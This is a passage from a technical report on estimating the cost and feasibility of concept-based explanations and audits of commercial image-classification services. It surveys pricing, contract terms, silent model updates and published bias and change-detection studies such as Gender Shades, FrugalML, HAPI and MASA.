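Running searches for several classes at once would reduce the classifier's idle time. At four queries a minute each, about 40 searches could share one running classifier, and its cost would fall to about 40 cents per class. Each search would still need its own two GPUs, at $25.00 per class. For a concept list, the explainer can prepare all the masked pictures before starting the classifier, then send them and stop it. AWS recommends this to customers who process images in batches.

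TrustRadius' *Azure Custom Vision Pricing* listed Microsoft's Custom Vision at $2 per 1,000 predictions and $10 per training hour in 2024. At that price, a 10,300-query concept list would cost $20.60. It would take 17 minutes at Microsoft's published standard limit of 10 transactions a second. The free tier allows 10,000 predictions a month, 300 fewer than this list needs. Microsoft limits a standard project to 500 tags, so a classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet classes wouldn't fit.

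Custom Vision is also closing on 25 September 2028, according to a Microsoft notice quoted in *How to migrate stamp and signature detection from customvision.ai?* (Pruteanu, 2025), a request for advice on a replacement. Anyone who needs to explain past decisions by such a classifier should store the answers they need before then.

Unlike other customers, owners of custom classifiers have the training pictures. They could train an open network on the same pictures and examine its weights directly, without paying for queries. But like any substitute model, the second network may rely on different concepts from the original.

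### Language models as classifiers

A customer can also give a picture to a multimodal language model, which accepts images and text, and ask it to choose among several classes. Steininger puts the price at about $0.34 per 1,000 images for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models (October 2026). For the most capable models, fullstackcv's *Cloud Vision APIs* gives a rough range of $5 to $20 per 1,000 images in 2026. The 10,300 queries would therefore cost about $3.50 with Flash-Lite and roughly $52 to $206 with the most capable models. The actual price depends on the length of the question, and listing 1,000 class names would make the question much longer.

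Whether these answers are useful for concept scores depends on what the service returns with the text. Some services include the probabilities of words the model could have written. If the answer is a single word, the explainer can use its probability much like the output of an ordinary classifier, although the service may return probabilities for only the most likely words.

Without these probabilities, the explainer gets only labels from the classifier. A user can prompt the model for a confidence score, but the model generates that score as text, and it may differ from the model's probability of outputting the label.

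If the model's answers to the same picture and question vary, the explainer can repeat the query and estimate an answer's probability from how often it appears. By the normal approximation, estimating it to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes up to 97 answers per picture. For 10,300 pictures, that is 999,100 queries, which cost about $340 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and $5,000 to $20,000 with the most capable models.

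Such precision for every picture is usually unnecessary, because a concept score is an average over many pairs. With one yes-or-no answer per picture, the randomness of the answers adds an error of at most about 0.20 to a score based on 50 pairs. Five answers per picture reduce this to about 0.09 and require 51,500 queries for the whole list, which would cost $17.51 with the cheaper model.

### Contract terms

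A customer who can afford the queries also needs permission to use the outputs to explain the classifier. Cloud contracts commonly contain clauses on benchmarking, reverse engineering and training competing models, and each affects a different part of the work.

A benchmarking clause can set conditions on tests or on what the customer discloses about them, so it mainly matters to someone who wants to publish a comparison of several services. A ban on reverse engineering is harder to interpret, because removing the water from a photograph and measuring how a score changes reveals something about the classifier but doesn't reproduce its software or weights. Whether the ban covers such a test depends on its wording.

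The substitute model carries the clearest contractual risk because it is built to imitate the paid service. Even if the user wants it only as an explanation, it could replace the service for some purposes. A clause might forbid training any model on the answers, or only one that competes with the provider. If it forbids training any model, a list of 26 concepts that takes 2,600 direct queries may be the only option, even for someone who plans to explain thousands of photographs.

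An academic purpose doesn't by itself release researchers from a contract. Those who need an exception have to find one in the terms or applicable law, or ask the provider for written permission. It makes sense to settle this before collecting the answers, particularly for a substitute model, because researchers may otherwise pay for 162,770 queries and then not be allowed to publish the model or even train it.

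## Studies carried out on live commercial services

A brief search of research papers found no concept explanation of a live commercial image classifier based on its output probabilities, though a longer search might. Tokas and colleagues did something close. They hid objects in photographs and measured the effect on GPT-4o's gendered words, but GPT-4o was writing captions, not choosing among classes. UNBOX and the agent from Li and colleagues ran only on local classifiers. Connecting the agent to a paid service would probably take little programming, because it already uses a short Python interface that accepts pictures and returns a confidence score for each.

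Researchers have sent millions of queries to commercial services for reasons other than explanation, mainly to look for bias, compare providers and track changes. Some of these studies come close to a concept explanation, and others show how quickly such an explanation could go out of date.

### Editing faces and counting labels

The nearest match is a study of bias. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, measured how the apparent gender of a face affects the labels that a service returns:

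1. They collected 64,500 pictures of people by searching the web for 129 job titles.
2. A neural network redrew the face at seven points between very feminine and very masculine. It changed only the facial skin and kept features such as smiling and age constant.
3. Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai each labelled the edited pictures.
4. For every label, the researchers calculated the share of pictures that received it at each of the seven points, divided by the share for the neutral face.
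5. They fitted a straight line to the seven results and took its slope.

The slope is a kind of concept score, with gender as the concept and the label as the class. For "secretary" on Clarifai it was −0.273. If the line passes through 1 at the neutral face, this slope implies that a clearly feminine face received the label about 1.75 times as often as a clearly masculine one. The slopes for "nurse" were much smaller, −0.073 at Google and −0.031 at Amazon, which on the same assumption means that feminine faces received the label about 16% and 6% more often. IBM's steepest slope towards men was 0.254, for "scientist". The services were generally less sensitive to edits of race, although IBM's steepest slope of all, −0.69 for "woman orator", came from those edits.

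Joo and Kärkkäinen calculated the slopes from whether a label appeared, and report that using the confidence scores instead made little difference. The edit may change several features at once, because the network learned "feminine" from celebrity photographs, in which women may wear more make-up.

The researchers don't state how many queries they made. If they sent all of their more than 300,000 edited pictures to all four services, they made at least 1.2 million. At current prices for label detection, 300,000 queries cost $450 at Google and $300 at Amazon. To save money, the researchers used five versions of each face instead of seven for race, which was still enough to show the effect.

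Hide and Seek needs only 100 queries per concept, but it selects photographs that show the concept and reads a probability for each. Counting labels takes far more pictures when the label is rare. If a service labels 1% of pictures "nurse", there is a 61% chance that a sample of 50 contains none with that label.

*Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) describes a smaller design, which rotated one photograph at a time through a full circle in three-degree steps and stored Google's labels and confidence scores at each step. This takes about 120 queries per picture, or 18 cents. Rotation is hardly a concept in the usual sense, but the same procedure would work for brightness or for the amount of water in the snorkel picture.

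### Choosing which service to call

In *FrugalML*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2020) looked for a way to get accurate answers from commercial services at the lowest price. They collected 612,139 samples labelled by services for three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and recognising speech. Each task had three paid services and one free model.

The 340,608 face photographs went to Google, Microsoft and Face++. At 2020 prices, sending every photograph to all three would have cost about $1,022. The other two tasks bring the calculated total to about $2,700.

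FrugalML calls one service first, often the free model. It accepts the answer if the confidence score is high enough and otherwise pays to call a second service. Both the required score and the choice of second service depend on the label the first service returned. On FER+, a collection of face photographs, FrugalML accepted "surprise" from the free model at a score of 0.86 but required 0.93 for "happy". With a single threshold, it would have either accepted wrong "happy" answers (at 0.86) or paid for unnecessary checks of "surprise" (at 0.93).

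The program learns these rules from labelled samples by maximising the expected share of correct answers while keeping the expected cost within a budget. About 3,000 samples were enough on every dataset.

On FER+, FrugalML matched the accuracy of Microsoft, the best single service, for $3.30 per 10,000 pictures instead of $10. It saved between 50% and 67% on the four face datasets and between 24% and 90% across all 12 datasets, with a median of about 52%.

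An explainer can't save money in the same way, because a cheaper classifier's answers describe only that classifier. FrugalML's answers would also be awkward to explain. Suppose the free model labels a face "happy" with a score of 0.95, and hiding the mouth lowers the score to 0.80. If 0.80 is too low for FrugalML to accept, it sends the masked picture to Microsoft's service. The concept score would then be the free model's confidence in the original picture minus Microsoft's confidence in the masked one.

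### How often services change

Providers update their models, so a customer who stays with one service can still be comparing two versions. In *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues repeatedly sent the same pictures to Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. They sent collections of 1,650 and 5,000 pictures 22 times each, about every eight days, and a collection of 30 pictures nine times. This works out to 146,570 queries per service, which would cost about $513 for all three services at current prices.

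The services changed their responses over time and documented the changes poorly. Two of them changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study. A program that searches for the exact text "Snorkel" would then record a probability of zero for every picture labelled "snorkel", which would make the concept scores worthless.

*Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) sorts such changes into types. A service may return more or fewer labels, replace a label with a broader or narrower one, or shift emphasis from a picture's subject to its colour or setting. Confidence scores also change, sometimes by far more than random noise would explain. A broader label causes the most trouble for an explainer, because the old and new scores then belong to different classes, as when "snorkel" becomes "diving equipment".

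The largest record of these changes is *HAPI*, short for "History of APIs" (an API is the interface through which a program uses a service). Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) built it by extending the FrugalML collection to six tasks, including image tagging, and repeating the queries between 2020 and 2022. They report 1,761,417 data points, exactly three times the 587,139 inputs in the three original tasks, but the number of paid answers was probably much higher. By this report's arithmetic, if every input in all six tasks went to three services in every round, the project made about 7.1 million queries and cost roughly $13,000. Image tagging accounts for 959,000 of those queries and about $1,000 of the cost.

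Performance changed for more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Image tagging changed a lot. On COCO, on which COCO-Stuff is based, accuracy rose by about 10% for Microsoft and 1% for Google between October 2020 and February 2022. For Everypixel, a smaller company, it fell by more than 20%, and the overlap between its old and new answers was below 30%. Facial emotion services hardly changed, with a few exceptions, such as Microsoft on FER+, where accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.4%.

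A service's answers can change in ways that matter for explanations even when its accuracy barely changes. Microsoft's emotion service changed about 3% of its answers on one face collection, but its accuracy stayed almost the same because corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. Scores can also change when labels do not. On a small set of spoken digits, the average confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7% in a year for recordings that kept the same label. A similar rise in an image classifier could be almost as large as the 0.42 that water scored in the snorkel example. In image tagging on COCO, average confidence changed by less than 3% for every service, but increases and decreases can cancel out in that average too.

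These measurements are at least four years old, so they establish that silent updates happen but say little about how often they happen now.

### Estimating a change from few queries

Repeating every query to find out whether a service has changed is expensive. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) developed MASA, a cheaper method that estimates the change in a service's confusion matrix. This table has a row for each true label and a column for each label the service returned. Each cell holds the share of all pictures with that combination, such as "sad" faces labelled "neutral".

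MASA starts with a labelled collection and the old confusion matrix. It works like this:

1. A cheap open model rates how difficult each picture is.
2. The program groups the pictures by true label and difficulty.
3. It queries the service with two random pictures from each group.
4. It estimates how much the answers vary within each group.
5. It sends the next picture from the group where another answer should reduce the error most, updates the estimate, and repeats until the budget runs out.

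The measure of variation for a group is

σ² = 1 − sum over all labels j of P(j)²

where P(j) is the share of the group's pictures that receive label j. If every picture receives the same label, σ is zero and more queries would teach the program nothing. The best division of the budget gives each group a number of queries proportional to its size multiplied by σ. Like the bandit methods for finding the most important concepts, MASA has to learn the variation while it spends the budget.

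For example, suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats. The service labels 95% of the dogs correctly and the rest as cats, but it labels the cats at random as dogs or cats. Then σ is 0.31 for dogs and 0.71 for cats, and 1,000 queries should include about 304 dogs and 696 cats.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy changed by more than one percentage point between spring 2020 and spring 2021 in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Two of the 12 involved images. The table shows how many queries were needed in those two cases to estimate the whole confusion matrix with an error of at most 1%, at 95% confidence. The error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all cells. The costs are based on prices at the time.

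| Service and face collection | MASA | Random sampling | Saving | Cost with MASA | Cost with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, FER+ | 2,600 | 19,900 | 87% | $2.60 | $19.90 |
| Google, EXPW | 4,200 | 17,900 | 77% | $6.30 | $26.85 |

Across all 12 cases, the saving ranged from 51% to 94%. However, the sample sizes come from a cautious statistical bound, and FER+ contains only 6,358 pictures. Querying each picture once would measure the change on that collection exactly for $6.36, so the practical saving there is 59% rather than 87%. For one collection of 2,000 recordings, even MASA's sample size exceeds the number of recordings.

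MASA suits services with few labels because its mathematical guarantee requires more than four queries for every combination of label and difficulty level. With three levels, that means more than 84 queries for seven emotions and more than 12,000 for 1,000 classes. MASA also needs true labels. It ignores confidence scores, so a service could pass the test even if its concept scores had changed.

### Explanations bought over several weeks

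An update in the middle of a study can distort a concept score. Suppose the service scores the swimmer picture 0.62 for "snorkel", and the provider then installs a new version that adds 0.10 to every snorkel score. The explainer sends the masked picture a week later, and it scores 0.30 instead of 0.20, so the concept score for water comes out as 0.32 instead of 0.42. Sending both pictures together prevents this error. But if half the concepts are scored on the old version and half on the new one, the ranking still doesn't accurately describe either version.

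Sending a fixed check set of pictures at intervals and comparing the answers with the stored ones can reveal an update, and it requires no true labels. If an update changes the labels of a share p of all pictures, the chance that n random pictures include at least one affected picture is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the smallest n for a 95% chance, with costs calculated at $1.00 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

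| Share of pictures with changed labels | Pictures in the check set | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $0.30 to $0.45 |
| 3% | 99 | $0.10 to $0.15 |
| 10% | 29 | $0.03 to $0.04 |
| 70% | 3 | less than 1 cent |

Sending the same 299 pictures before, halfway through and after the 103-concept study to check whether the network has been replaced would take 897 queries and add about 9% to the bill. If the service always returns identical scores for an identical picture, far fewer pictures would be enough, because a new network would probably change nearly every score at least slightly.

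The check doesn't show when between two rounds the update happened, so all queries since the last successful check are suspect. In the worst case, the whole study would have to be repeated, at a cost of $10.30 to $15.45. For the substitute model, which used 162,770 answers, the cost would be $163 to $244.

Weekly checks for model updates make little sense for someone who spreads a study over many months to use free queries, because four checks of 299 pictures take 1,196 queries, more than Google's free monthly allowance of 1,000. A paying customer can send all 10,300 queries within minutes under Google's rate limit, which leaves little time for an update. The risk of an update during the study is much greater for UNBOX. Searching for 1,000 classes one after another can take 174 days, so the first and last descriptions could easily come from different versions of the model.

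A changed label list doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. To check, the explainer could retest the five highest-scoring concepts with 15 pairs each, which takes 150 queries and costs 15 to 23 cents.

### Audits with a few thousand pictures

The best-known study of commercial image services had a smaller query budget than most of these methods. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether services that guess a person's gender work equally well for everyone. They built a more balanced test collection of 1,270 people because the existing ones consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another). They then compared the error rates of three commercial services on photographs grouped by gender and skin type.

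With one photograph per person, the audit takes 1,270 × 3 = 3,810 queries, which would cost $3.81 to $5.72 at $1.00 to $1.50 per 1,000. Most of the work was collecting and labelling the photographs, which the query count excludes.

According to *Gender Shades* (2018), Digital Government Hub's catalogue entry on the study, the services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A gap that large can be detected with few pictures. With only 30 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 17 percentage points, half the gap (own calculation).

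*Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (McDuff, Ma and colleagues, 2019) says that the audit led to improvements in the services, and cites a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini. Repeating the test on the same three services would again take 3,810 queries.

McDuff and colleagues replaced photographs with generated faces. They trained an image generator on 20,000 pictures so that it could draw men and women of four broad ethnic appearances. They then had people check 400 of its faces, and only seven had an intended gender that most of the judges disagreed with.

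Their search resembles UNBOX's. The program generates a face, queries the service, and uses the answer to choose the next face, but the answer is only "right" or "wrong" instead of a probability. It uses Bayesian optimisation to look for failures and favours faces that differ from earlier ones. Each trial took 400 queries, which would cost 40 to 60 cents at the prices above. With this budget, the search found almost 50% more failures of IBM's service than testing random faces did.

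IBM's service failed to detect 16.9% of the Black faces but only 4.0% of the Northeast Asian ones. The error rate for gender, however, was highest for Northeast Asian faces, at 20.0%. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018), an earlier study by McDuff and two other researchers, tested four services with computer-simulated faces. With 1,000 faces, Bayesian optimisation revealed differences between groups, but random sampling did not.

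These audits show who receives wrong answers, but not which visual property causes the errors. McDuff and colleagues suspect that facial hair, fringes and make-up affect the gender guesses for Northeast Asian faces. If the service returned a score with its guess, Hide and Seek could test all three with 50 pairs each, which would take 300 queries and cost 30 to 45 cents. It seems sensible to locate the errors with a cheap audit first, then use a short concept list to explain them.

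### Whether outputs are enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. With access to the weights, they can use gradients to look for inputs that make the model fail, examine its internal features, and train it further to see how its behaviour changes.

The UNBOX experiments give some support to this view. The researchers knew which ImageNet classes had spurious features only because others had examined a classifier's internal features. When an UNBOX search fails, as it did for "howler monkey", an auditor can't tell from the outputs whether the classifier or the image generator is responsible. With the weights, the auditor could at least look at the features directly.

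*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that output-only access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries work on any kind of model and show how the particular system under audit actually behaves. They are also easy to repeat and avoid some of the risks of disclosing a model's internals. The paper leaves open which situations require more access.

The two positions are compatible, because "necessary" and "sufficient" are different claims. Whether outputs are enough depends on what the auditor wants to prove. They are enough to prove that a fault exists, as with the gender classifiers, but proving that there are no serious faults is much harder. If a service makes no mistakes on 300 random pictures, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, but only for pictures of the same kind. In the minivan experiment, a network that rarely failed on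 the generated pictures failed on more than a third of the matching real photographs.

Access to weights usually requires the provider's cooperation, and a provider with something to hide has little reason to give it. An outsider with an ordinary account can choose the test images, test the version that other customers receive, and publish an unwelcome result, as far as the contract allows. The provider can still close the account or change the model, so auditors should save every answer with its date.

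Access to the probabilities of all classes lies between these two levels. It still needs the provider's help, but it reveals much less than access to the weights. It would also avoid the extra queries that top-five lists require when an explanation covers many classes. However, it would make the service easier to imitate with a substitute model, so a provider might grant it only to selected auditors.
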